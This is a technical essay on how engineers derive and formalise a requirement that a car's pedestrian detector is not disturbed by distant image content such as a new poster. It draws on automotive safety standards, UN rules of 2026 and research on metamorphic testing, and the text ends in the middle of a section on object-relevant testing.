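Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, a vehicle systems supplier, set out the chain of causes in ISO 21448 and extend it to neural networks in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). Their chain starts with a *safety concern*, a source of functional insufficiencies in a network. A *triggering condition* in the driving scene activates such an insufficiency and causes an *output insufficiency*, such as a missed object. The vehicle may then behave hazardously.

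In the pedestrian scene, the safety concern is that the network has learned from a limited set of surroundings and can react to new ones in unintended ways. The functional insufficiency is that the pedestrian's score depends on distant image content. The new poster is the triggering condition, the missing box is the output insufficiency, and the car keeping its speed is the hazardous behaviour. The car may still slow down despite the missing box, for instance if a radar detects the pedestrian.

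Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers should address the causes of a missed detection as well as the missed detection itself, because very different causes can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. For example, fog and a poster can each make the detector miss a pedestrian. More training images taken in fog would help with the fog but might not help with the poster.

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. An untested poster that would cause the network to miss an object is an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a test reveals it, the scenario becomes known, and engineers can retrain the network or restrict where the car may drive. Abrecht and colleagues report that clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and that clause 13 requires monitoring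 once the vehicles are in use.

This process works well when a few causes account for most of the risk. It is slower for posters, because finding one harmful picture removes one scenario and leaves the effects of all untested pictures unknown. To make real progress, engineers must show something about a whole class of surroundings at once.

Developers could estimate the remaining risk by driving. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *d* kilometres is e<sup>−λ*d*</sup>. At the target rate, this probability falls to 5% after about 3 million km, so a fleet that drives that far without an event supports the target with 95% confidence.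 The calculation assumes that future roads resemble those the fleet has driven, but a new advertising campaign could change the posters on thousands of streets in a week.

### From the hazard to the robustness property

Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 start from what could happen to people and work back to the technical parts. In ISO 26262, the hazard analysis rates each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where people can hardly control a C3 event). These ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D. The table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough.

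For the pedestrian, the derivation could run as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Hazard.** A driverless car travelling at 50 km/h fails to brake for a pedestrian who is crossing its lane 40 m ahead. The collision can kill (S3), pedestrians are common in city traffic (E4), and no driver can intervene (C3). The sum is 10, so a fault that causes this event rates ASIL D.
2. **Safety goal.** The car shall not hit a pedestrian in its path if timely braking can prevent it.
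3. **Requirement on perception.** The car covers 13.9 m each second. If it brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, it stops within about 21 m. This leaves 19 m, or 1.4 s, for perception to report the pedestrian. At 30 frames a second, that is 41 frames.
4. **AI safety requirement.** The tracker and the fusion stage need part of the 1.4 s, so the engineers might allow the detector at most 15 consecutive misses of any clearly visible pedestrian within 40 m, in all surroundings that the operational design domain includes.
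5. **Robustness property.** If the detector finds a pedestrian in one set of surroundings, a change confined to image content beyond the margin shall not make it lose that pedestrian.

The poster can stay in view for longer than 1.4 s, so a detector that reacts to it could use up the entire allowance.

The fifth step is necessary because nobody can list "all surroundings". A description of the operational design domain can name weather, road types and traffic participants but not every arrangement of pixels, which Abrecht and colleagues count among their safety concerns. The robustness property replaces the list with a comparison between two images. Its exact wording must also specify the margin, the permitted changes and what counts as a loss.

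Engineers have to combine the property with a requirement on how many pedestrians the detector finds in ordinary images. Otherwise, a detector that never finds a pedestrian would be acceptable, since it satisfies the property by having no detections to lose.

ISO 26262 rates malfunctions, and an intact detector has none, so the ASIL from the first step does not settle how to treat the poster. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show how much the ISO 26262 and SOTIF analyses can differ, using a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If a malfunction switches the feature on when the car is on a similar road nearby, the ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give QM. The SOTIF analysis covers a fault-free version in which perception mistakes that road for the motorway. It uses only severity and controllability, and both are above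 zero, so the developers still have to assess the remaining risk. For the same reason, a supplier cannot use a QM rating to argue that a pedestrian detector needs no robustness analysis.

Abbaspour and colleagues list several starting points that ISO/PAS 8800 names for AI safety requirements, including functional requirements, safety requirements passed down from the system to its AI part, the definition of the input space, a set of AI safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. They apply these to the module that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain. From the property "robustness", they derive a requirement that accuracy fall by less than 1% under position errors of 5 m, blurred or noisy camera frames, and light to moderate rain or fog.

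They offer this as a proof of concept for a different function, but a similar requirement for pedestrian detection would not control interference. Noise, blur and fog alter the whole image, so passing a test that uses them gives no direct evidence about the effect of a distant poster. An average limit is also too loose. If the detector normally finds 1,000 pedestrians in a test set, a limit that allows any drop below 1% would still let a new poster hide nine of them.

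The detector may not meet the property. Skoglund and colleagues describe this as a normal part of the ISO/PAS 8800 process, in which the requirement goes back to the designers of the surrounding system. The designers can narrow the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or build in redundancy. For the pedestrian, a second sensor that does not register printed pictures would make detection depend less on the camera.

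### When the poster is a threat

If someone designs a poster to make detectors miss pedestrians, the case also falls under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Its *threat analysis and risk assessment* rates an attack's impact and feasibility. It uses feasibility instead of exposure because how often a situation arises by chance is a poor guide to how often someone will cause it deliberately. If one ordinary poster in a million disturbs the detector, most cars will rarely encounter one, but an attacker who finds such a picture can use it every time.

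Pavlitska and colleagues combine this assessment with the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and apply both to the known weaknesses of neural networks. One of their threats is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the resulting risk as high. The need to get close is less of an obstacle with a distant poster, which touches neither the car nor the pedestrian. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and are not based on observed attacks.

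Engineers sometimes differ on how to separate chance events from attacks. Abrecht and colleagues treat an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to deceive a network, as a triggering condition within ISO 21448. This is a reasonable description of the mechanism, which is the same whether or not anyone intended the effect. A detector that ignores distant content also resists both ordinary and adversarial posters. However, while testing a sample of ordinary posters can support a claim about chance events, a claim about attacks requires a search for the picture that most disrupts the detector.

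### Lists of AI properties and the case for more specific ones

Pavlitska and colleagues summarise the model-related safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800 as robustness, generalisation capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They consider this list too broad for perception in automated vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has six properties for automotive cameras, but they find these less closely tied to the technical behaviour of neural networks. They prefer a taxonomy by Sämann and colleagues of five shortcomings of the networks themselves. Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns, grouped by whether they come from the open world, the data, the network or its evaluation.

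| List | Entries | Entry closest to a distant change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, model-related | Robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias, fairness | Robustness |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, camera perception | Specificability, generalisation, domain shift, robustness, diversity, confidence | Robustness |
| Sämann and colleagues | Lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility, robustness | Lack of robustness |
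| Abrecht and colleagues | 14 concerns in four groups | Brittleness |

The criticism of the ISO list is partly justified. A supplier could test "robustness" with rain and noise and "generalisation" with images from another city, without ever changing a pedestrian's surroundings while keeping the pedestrian the same. But ISO/PAS 8800 has to serve every use of AI in a vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues apply it to a network that estimates the charge of a battery, which involves no images. A list that covers both battery estimation and pedestrian detection has to be general, and the project has to supply the detail, as Abbaspour and colleagues did for their module.

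*Brittleness* comes closest to describing the poster. Abrecht and colleagues define it as large changes in the prediction after input changes that do not alter the "local semantics", meaning what is present at that place in the image. In their example, a detector labels a monkey as a person after someone pastes a guitar onto the picture. The guitar is close to the monkey, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of a distant change, but the definition also applies to distant changes. Their list leaves out recurrent networks and systems with feedback, so it doesn't cover a poster whose influence persists in a network's memory.

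Other entries in the same list explain why the problem is hard to find. Training and test data never cover all surroundings, average scores can hide rare failures, and engineers cannot inspect a network to learn what it relies on. Interference can involve all of these, so a team that classifies it only as "brittleness" may overlook the gaps in its data.

None of the four lists distinguishes changes by where in the image they occur. In their accounts of the standards, Abrecht, Pavlitska, Abbaspour, Skoglund, Chen and their colleagues also mention no clause on how one part of an image may influence detections in another. Engineers therefore have to derive the requirement from the general provisions on robustness and functional insufficiencies, as in the five steps above.

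### Why "freedom from interference" does not transfer

In ISO 26262, *freedom from interference* means that a failure in one element of a system cannot spread to another and make it violate a safety requirement. If one chip runs both the braking software and a music player, for example, engineers give each program its own area of memory and a guaranteed share of processor time, so that a crash in the player cannot overwrite the braking data or delay the brakes. They can then test the braking software without repeating the tests for each song the player might play.

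The same kind of separation would help the pedestrian's detection, because tests of pedestrian detection would no longer depend on the poster. But the concept applies to elements, which are parts of a design with fixed boundaries. The region around a pedestrian moves between frames, and the same network weights process both it and the poster. Memory protection cannot separate two regions when the network adds their features together.

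The concept also assumes a failure that spreads, but a poster is not a failure. The braking software needs nothing from the music player, so engineers can separate them without losing anything useful. A detector, however, benefits from nearby context, as the experiments by Kayhan and van Gemert showed, and a rule against all influence from outside the bounding box would remove that benefit.

Freedom from interference still matters for the hardware and software around the network, for example when the detector shares a chip with other programs. Engineers could also create a boundary inside perception by running the network separately on small crops of the image. They would then have to show that no later step, such as a shared limit on the number of boxes, lets one crop affect the detections in another.

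### What regulators require in late 2026

ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers must satisfy the law to sell a vehicle. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, with identical requirements under two treaties. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, has no such recognition.

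The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted, probably at the end of January 2027.

The rules cover perception as part of the whole driving task, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. They do not prescribe fixed test procedures. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety management system and a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative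 told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

A manufacturer who has never tested for interference would therefore not fail a prescribed test. But the approval authority can ask why detection recall measured in some surroundings should hold in others, and the robustness property would be one answer. How far authorities press such questions may depend on guidance still in preparation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that includes guidance on evidence.

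Papers from autumn 2026 listed on GlobalAutoRegs suggest that a specific test for perception is not coming soon. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's organisational processes, which would avoid AI tests for individual products. The UK noted that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision. Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace. A requirement on detections alone would not fully cover these systems.

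The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, give criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and for judging validation results, especially from simulation. A 2026 amendment includes perceiving the vehicle's environment in its definition of a "tactical function". Pavlitska and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. But the Act leaves motor vehicles largely to the approval rules, so it affects a pedestrian detector indirectly.

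The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is updating voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The possible chapters include safety cases, system capabilities, and verification and validation, but none deals specifically with perception.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standards will add technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The draft was going through approval in June 2026 and included standardised test scenarios, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on the state-run site China.org.cn. Standardised scenarios make results comparable between manufacturers, but if the scenery is standardised too, a car can pass every scenario without its detector ever processing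 an unfamiliar poster.

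## Writing the requirement in a form that can be tested

The robustness property derived above is that a change beyond the margin shall not make the detector lose a pedestrian it has found. Testers cannot check it in this form, because they could disagree about whether a box that has shrunk by a third still counts, or whether the detector has to cope with a street painted entirely black. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar gap, where a specification may leave open whether a detector must find every object within range of the lidar (a laser scanner) or every object above a certain size in pixels. Until the car maker and the supplier settle such questions, any behaviour is acceptable.

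### The parts of the specification

The specification first defines the object to be detected. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends listing what the system must perceive, such as a pedestrian's pose, extent and activity, together with conditions that affect perception, such as lighting, occlusion and clothing. It also recommends setting a detection range for each scenario and limits on uncertainty and timing. A requirement about interference needs at least the object's class, its reference box *b*, and the distances and visibility conditions in which the requirement applies.

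The *protected region* is the box plus the margin *m* on every side, and no pixel in it may change. With a margin of 100 pixels, the pedestrian's region measures 240 × 300 = 72,000 pixels, or 3.5% of the frame, so about 96.5% of the image may change, including the poster. A margin of 300 pixels would reduce the part that may change to about 78% and allow the detection to depend on anything within 300 pixels of the pedestrian.

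A fixed number of pixels covers less of the street as the car approaches a pedestrian. If an adult 1.7 m tall is 100 pixels high at 40 m, 100 pixels correspond to 1.7 m at that distance but only 0.85 m at 20 m. Engineers can avoid this by making the margin equal to the height of the box, but the requirement is then weaker at close range, because the protected region of a pedestrian 10 m away would fill about half the frame.

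The requirement also has to specify which changes are permitted outside the region. The widest set allows any pixel values there, including noise that no camera would record. A narrower set allows only scenes that could occur in the operational design domain, and an even narrower one allows only a catalogue of edits, such as other posters or a parked bus. The widest set is the easiest to define exactly, because no formula defines which scenes could occur on a real road. It also makes the requirement hardest to satisfy, because it includes noise like that of Doan and colleagues.

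The last two parts are the output that has to survive and the *quantifier*, which fixes how many of the permitted changes the claim covers. Let *F*(*x*) be the list of detections for image *x*. The specification then reads:

- *found*(*x*, *o*) holds if *F*(*x*) contains a detection of the same class as object *o*, with a confidence of at least *τ*, that covers at least a share *γ* of the box *b*.
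- *D*(*x*, *o*) is the set of images *x*′ that agree with *x* on every pixel of the protected region and still contain *o*.
- For every image *x*, every object *o* in *x* and every *x*′ in *D*(*x*, *o*): *found*(*x*, *o*) ⇒ *found*(*x*′, *o*).

In words, if the detector finds an object in one image, it also finds it in every image that differs only beyond the margin.

### Still detected, or detected as before

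An *absolute form* of the specification would instead require *found*(*x*′, *o*) whatever the detector returned for the first image. A *relative form* compares two runs of the detector, a method that software testers call metamorphic testing. The formula above is a one-way relative form, because it restricts losing a detection but not gaining one. A two-way version requires the output for the object to be the same in both images.

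| First image | Changed image | Absolute form, applied to the changed image | Two-way relative form | One-way relative form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Met | Met | Met |
| Found | Missed | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Missed | Found | Met | Violated | Met |
| Missed | Missed | Violated | Met | Met |

The forms disagree in the last two rows. If adding a poster causes the detector to find a pedestrian it had missed, the car is safer in that frame, but the change violates the two-way form. If the detector misses the pedestrian both with and without the poster, the result satisfies both relative forms, but the car may still hit the pedestrian.

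Relative forms remain popular because they need no labels, whereas the absolute form requires somebody to mark where the pedestrians are. For a relative test, a tester can take the detector's own box in the first image as *b* and check whether the detector still reports it in the second, although the test will then also count the disappearance of a ghost object as a failure.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, define two testable requirements. *Correctness-preservation* compares the component's accuracy on changed images with its accuracy on the originals, which requires labels. *Prediction-preservation* compares the component's output for each changed image with its output for the original, so it needs no labels. In a small example, they changed the brightness of three photographs to produce six new ones. An image classifier was right on one-third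 of the originals and one-third of the changed images, so it met correctness-preservation. It failed prediction-preservation because its answer for one of the six changed images differed from its answer for the original.

Both requirements apply to averages, and under the first, correctness-preservation, new detections can hide lost ones. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians. After the posters change, it misses 20 of those 900 but finds 20 others. Recall is still 90%, so correctness-preservation holds even though 20 pedestrians are no longer detected. A requirement against interference therefore has to compare results object by object.

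The one-way and two-way forms of the requirement are equivalent if it covers every starting image. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian beside poster A but finds the same pedestrian beside poster B. Replacing A with B gains a detection, which the one-way form allows, but replacing B with A loses one, which it forbids. A gain in a test is therefore also evidence of interference, even though it looks like an improvement.

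If the relative form holds for every permitted change, one image in which the detector finds a given pedestrian is enough to establish the absolute form, that it finds that pedestrian in all permitted surroundings. The earlier example would then need 1,000 successful tests instead of a billion. This reduction is the main reason to want the relative form, and it depends on the relative form holding without exception.

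### Every change, or nearly every change

Testing can disprove a claim about every permitted change by finding one harmful poster, but it can prove the claim only if there are few enough changes to try them all. Otherwise, engineers need a mathematical proof about the detector, such as a hard limit on its reach or a certificate.

The probabilistic alternative is

Pr[ *found*(*x*, *o*) ⇒ *found*(*x*′, *o*) ] ≥ 1 − *ε*,

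where *x* and *o* come from a stated distribution of street scenes and *x*′ from a stated distribution of changes. Evidence for it consists of independent samples from those distributions, and the number needed grows as *ε* shrinks. The two kinds of evidence do not substitute for each other. A search that finds one harmful pattern says almost nothing about *ε*, and a million passed samples do not exclude a harmful pattern.

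A probabilistic claim holds only for its stated distribution, so it covers neither a new advertising campaign nor an attacker who chooses the poster.

If the requirement averages over pedestrians, a detector with *ε* = 0.001 could lose one pedestrian in every thousand under *all* changed surroundings and still pass. Wording the requirement as "for every pedestrian in the test set, with probability at least 1 − *ε* over the surroundings" rules this out. The requirement should also count failures per encounter instead of per frame, because a poster that stays in view can make 15 misses in a row almost as likely as one.

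*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) attaches a probability to an absolute requirement and applies it to a small YOLO detector on COCO photographs. With at least 90% probability, the reported boxes should include one of the right class that covers at least 60% of the object's box. The method uses labelled calibration images to set how many of the detector's boxes to report. Guarantees of this type hold on average for new images from the same source as the calibration images, so they do not extend to a street with posters unlike any in COCO.

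Anyone setting a statistical test has to decide whether a component fails only when a drop in performance is demonstrated, or passes only when the absence of a drop is. Hu and colleagues chose the second, requiring 95% confidence that performance has not dropped. Under added noise, the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. It failed the check, although the drop could easily have been chance. A component whose true accuracy did not change would pass only about once in 20 attempts, because passing requires a clear improvement in the estimate. A usable requirement therefore has to allow a small, stated loss.

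*Coverage criteria*, a middle ground between proof and random sampling, divide the conditions into cells and require evidence in each. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) attaches every performance requirement to a bounded set of conditions. In an example adapted from Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi's *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), the requirement is that when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position, under all conditions in the stated set.

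The sets come from a table of ways a camera can degrade. Six factors related to use, including scratches, dirt and a displaced sensor, have two or three states each. These give 144 combinations, or 108 without the contradictory ones. Four other groups of factors have between 12 and 72 combinations each. Listed separately, the five groups have 252 combinations in total, but combining every group with the others would produce about 80 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work.

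Their table describes the camera but not the scenery, so a project would have to add its own factors for distant changes. Eight directions from the pedestrian, four distances, three sizes and ten kinds of content would make 960 cells. Covering them all would prevent a tester from placing every poster on the right-hand side of the road. But a single passed test in the cell "large poster, far right" does not test other large posters there, so even full coverage of the grid would not support a claim about every change or a value for *ε*.

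### When distant content should count

Some critics would reject the requirement because a sensible observer uses distant evidence. Suppose that a certain faint upright shape seen at night is a pedestrian in 5% of cases on an open road and in 50% of cases beside a zebra crossing. If the crossing's markings lie outside the protected region, a detector that meets the requirement must treat the shape the same way in both places. It could report every such shape and be wrong 95% of the time on the open road, or report none and miss the half that are pedestrians at the crossing.

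Shadows raise the same problem. With the sun 20° above the horizon, an adult casts a shadow 4.7 m long. If it falls sideways, it extends about 275 pixels from the feet of the pedestrian 40 m away, beyond a margin of 100 pixels. Removing most of the shadow is therefore permitted, even though it is good evidence that somebody is standing there.

The usual reply is to limit the requirement to objects that people can see. Hu and colleagues developed this idea for image changes such as frost, blur and noise. Their principle is that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's. They scored each change by how much it visibly reduced image quality, from 0 for no loss to 1. About 2,000 participants then saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues set the requirement's limit at the score where people's performance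 dropped significantly. For frost, a component has to maintain its accuracy at scores up to 0.84.

This experiment tested the classification of whole images, and its score does not transfer to posters. The score is based on a quality measure that suits changes resembling a weaker signal with added noise, and replacing one picture with another is a very different kind of change. If the score were computed on the protected region alone, it would always be 0 because no pixel there has changed.

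A simpler and more suitable test is to show people only the protected region, with everything else black, and ask whether it contains a pedestrian. If nearly all of them say yes, the region holds enough evidence by itself, and the detector does not need the distant scene. A person in full daylight passes this test even with the far end of the shadow blacked out. The faint shape at night fails it, so the strict requirement does not apply and the detector may use the zebra crossing as evidence.

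That settles the two cases above, but the test then excludes the pedestrians who are hardest to see, and the car can hit them as easily as anyone else. They need a separate requirement, such as a lower speed at night or a thermal camera. A supplier could also set the threshold so high that only the pedestrians who are easiest to see remain, so the specification should state what share the test excludes. Engineers cannot reuse a threshold from someone else's experiment either. Hu and colleagues found a limit for frost of 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution.

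Pictures and reflections of people are harder. A life-sized person printed on the side of a bus looks like a pedestrian if one sees only the figure and 1.7 m around it, but the wheels and roof of the bus show that it is an advertisement. The definition of *D*(*x*, *o*) requires that the object still be present, so the specification covers only real people and the detector may ignore the printed one. In practice, a detector that uses the wheels and roof to dismiss the print may also dismiss a real person standing in front of the bus, which would violate the specification. The safest way to comply is to report both and let a sensor that measures depth reject the print. The visibility condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The project must also accept some false alarms from the camera and have someone label which figures are real.

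### How much of the pedestrian the box must cover

The specification still needs a justified value for *γ*. IoU is a poor basis for choosing it because it penalises a box that is too large as much as one that leaves part of the person exposed. *USC* ("uncompromising spatial constraints"; Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) starts from collision avoidance instead and requires the predicted box to cover the object completely as seen from the car.

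In the image, they replace IoU with the share of the reference box that the prediction covers. The earlier box of the right size, shifted by 10 pixels, has an IoU of 0.6 and covers 75% of the pedestrian. A centred box of 60 × 120 pixels has a lower IoU (4,000 / 7,200 = 0.56) but covers the pedestrian completely. A planner that steers around this larger box will avoid the pedestrian, while one that steers around the shifted box may hit an arm.

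Liao and colleagues work with three-dimensional boxes, so they add a condition on distance. Seen from above, the nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther from the car than the nearest point of the object, and the sides that face the car must not cross. Without this condition, a box that is too large and too far away could cover a person in the image even though the person is standing several metres in front of it.

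To check whether the stricter measure is relevant to safety, the researchers tested twelve versions of two camera detectors in a simulated car park, with 100 runs each. A pedestrian crossed the car's path, and the car braked fully whenever the detector reported something within braking range. The collision rate had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with mAP and 0.93 with a score that combines coverage with general accuracy. With only twelve models, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score. Ten of the twelve models were retrained versions of one detector. The result favours coverage as a criterion but does not prove that it predicts collisions better on the road.

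Full coverage alone would accept a box around the entire image, so the specification also needs an upper limit on size. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, provide a way to derive one. They prove that if a prediction has an IoU of at least *α* with the object, enlarging its width and height by the factor

*k* = (2 − *α*) / *α*

always covers the object. The worst case is a prediction that lies inside the true box, against one edge, and is too short in one direction. For *α* = 0.5 the factor is 3, which turns a box of 40 × 100 pixels into one of 120 × 300. For *α* = 0.8 it is only 1.5.

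If the planner keeps a fixed distance from every box, the boxes need less enlargement. For a pedestrian box 0.68 m wide, a buffer of 0.34 m on each side adds one full width and reduces the necessary factor from 3 to 2. Engineers could also measure the enlargement that their training images require, which is usually smaller than the derived factor. Schuster and colleagues point out that the measured value is safe only if new images resemble the old ones, whereas the derived factor holds for any image in which the IoU stays above *α*. A new poster can shift a box in ways that the training images never showed, so the derived factor is the better choice here, although it doesn't help if the poster makes the box disappear.

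### Which pedestrians the requirement covers

A detector needs to meet the strictest requirement only for some of the people in view. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) defines a *critical area* near the car, whose size depends on factors such as how hard the car can brake. Inside this area, the detector must find every object, and its boxes may deviate from the true ones only as far as the planner's buffer allows. Outside it, reasonable performance is enough. Cheng wrote this specification for a detector that finds cars in lidar data, but the division into areas applies equally well to cameras. The method guarantees robustness only for the training data.

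A fixed area can be too small because people move. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, call a zone *complete* if it contains every object that could become dangerous and *sound* if it contains no others. The zone must be complete, but if it is complete and not sound, the requirement is only stricter than necessary.

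The zone in which another vehicle is dangerous can be computed backwards from a collision. The calculation starts with all states in which two vehicles touch and finds every earlier state from which some combination of steering, accelerating and braking could lead to contact before the car has stopped. The result depends on the speed and direction of both vehicles. In a test on the nuScenes driving dataset, a detector reported 4,644 vehicles that did not exist. A circle with the car's stopping distance as its radius contained 305 of these, and the computed zone contained 35. Thirteen of the 35 lay outside the circle, so the circle was too large overall and still missed some dangerous positions.

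Topan and colleagues leave pedestrians and missed objects to future work, but the same idea gives a rough zone for the pedestrian scene. A car that has missed the pedestrian keeps its speed of 50 km/h and covers 40 m in 2.9 seconds. In that time, someone running at 3 m/s covers 8.6 m. A complete zone must therefore extend at least 8.6 m to each side of the car's path at that distance, or about 500 pixels in the image. A zone that followed the lane would leave out a child running from the pavement.

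Researchers disagree about how serious ghost detections are. For automated driving, Cheng treats only missed objects as a safety matter and ghosts as a performance matter. He reverses these priorities for driver assistance, where the driver can still brake for a missed object but a ghost may cause a rear-end collision. Topan and colleagues derive a safety requirement for automated vehicles that ghosts shall not cause braking harder than 3.5 m/s². The second view seems more convincing, since a following driver cannot tell what kind of system made the car ahead brake. A project that reports the printed person on the bus as a precaution should therefore limit ghosts in a separate requirement.

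### Requirements over time

The specification has to refer to sequences of frames, because a planner can work around one missed frame but not a full second of them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues designed a formal language for this purpose, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. One of their examples requires the system to classify every new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. They motivate this requirement with the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software kept changing the pedestrian's class and could not predict their path. If the rule is too strict, engineers can relax it to require the right class in four out of five frames.

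The language can also specify where boxes lie, for instance by requiring a car's box to overlap its own earlier position by at least 10% for three frames. Some checks need no labels, since a box that jumps across the image is an error wherever the true object is. A program evaluates the formulas on recorded data, which can take very long for arbitrary formulas, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a subset that it can check in polynomial time. *PerceMon* (2021) uses a related logic to monitor boxes, classes and confidence scores while the system runs.

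These formulas describe one stream of data, while the relative form compares two. Engineers could merge the detections from the original and the changed recording into one stream and write formulas about the pairs. They have to replay a recording for this, because in a real drive or an interactive simulation, a car that fails to detect the pedestrian moves differently, and after a few frames the cameras in the two runs no longer record the same view.

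### A complete requirement for the pedestrian scene

The parts now combine into one requirement. Its numbers are illustrative, and a project would derive them from its own car, camera and roads.

This requirement applies when the car travels at up to 50 km/h within its operational design domain, a real pedestrian is up to 40 m ahead and no more than 9 m to the side of the car's path, and at least 95 of 100 viewers recognise the person from the protected region alone. The protected region is the reference box plus a margin equal to the box's height, which is 100 pixels at 40 m. In a recorded approach, any content outside this region may change to other content that the operational design domain includes, but the pixels inside it must stay identical in every frame as it enters the detector. The detector finds the pedestrian in a frame if it returns a "pedestrian" box with a confidence of at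 least 0.25 that, when enlarged by a factor of 1.5, covers the whole reference box and has at most three times the reference box's area. If the detector never misses the pedestrian for more than 15 consecutive frames in the original recording, the same shall hold after every permitted change.

The factor of 1.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.8, and the limit of 15 frames comes from the time the car needs to brake. The separate requirement on recall in ordinary images still applies. A supplier without a proof can offer a weaker version that replaces "after every permitted change" with "in at least 99.99% of approaches" under a stated distribution of surroundings.

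Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in all 60 frames of a recorded approach, but misses the pedestrian in frames 20 to 39 when the other poster is in place. The detector fails because these 20 misses are consecutive. It would pass if they were scattered over the approach in runs of two or three. This test does not cover a bright panel that changes the camera's exposure, so the project needs another requirement for the camera.

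## Tests with ordinary changes to the surroundings

The simplest way to test whether a new poster can hide a pedestrian from a detector is to edit a photograph, leave the pedestrian unchanged, and run the detector on both versions. Researchers have done this since at least 2018, first by pasting extra objects into pictures and later by replacing whole backgrounds. They used pictures of ordinary things, whereas Doan and colleagues optimised noise against the detector. However, two of the researchers' tools also favour positions where the detector is likely to fail.

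### Objects pasted into photographs

In 2018, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a COCO photograph of a living room and moved it across the picture. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, or changed a chair's label to couch. The detector had been trained on COCO and, at 43% mAP, was the most accurate of the five they used.

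A detector might fail on an elephant in a living room just because the combination is unusual, so the researchers also copied objects from one place to another within the same photograph, which adds no new class to the scene. Detections still changed, although some of the copies partly hid other objects.

To measure how often this happens, they moved pasted objects in steps of five pixels across 29 images and compared the boxes before and after. With a matching threshold of 0.5, the pasted object changed the result at 20.6% of positions. The share was 4.5% at positions where it covered none of the original boxes, so most of the effect came from covering them. The exact meaning of the 4.5% is unclear because the paper describes the threshold in two ways. The formula in the text applies it to the average overlap across all boxes in the image, so losing one object out of ten would not count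 as a change, but the caption of the results applies it to each pair of boxes, so the same loss would count.

Pasting also leaves abrupt edges around the object, which Rosenfeld and colleagues note may be unlike anything in the training images. The editing itself could therefore cause some of the changes in the detections.

### Testing by the thousand

*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) turns this kind of comparison into two rules. The result should stay similar if everything except the target object changes, and it should change if the target object disappears. The second rule is needed because a program that reports a pedestrian in every image would satisfy the first.

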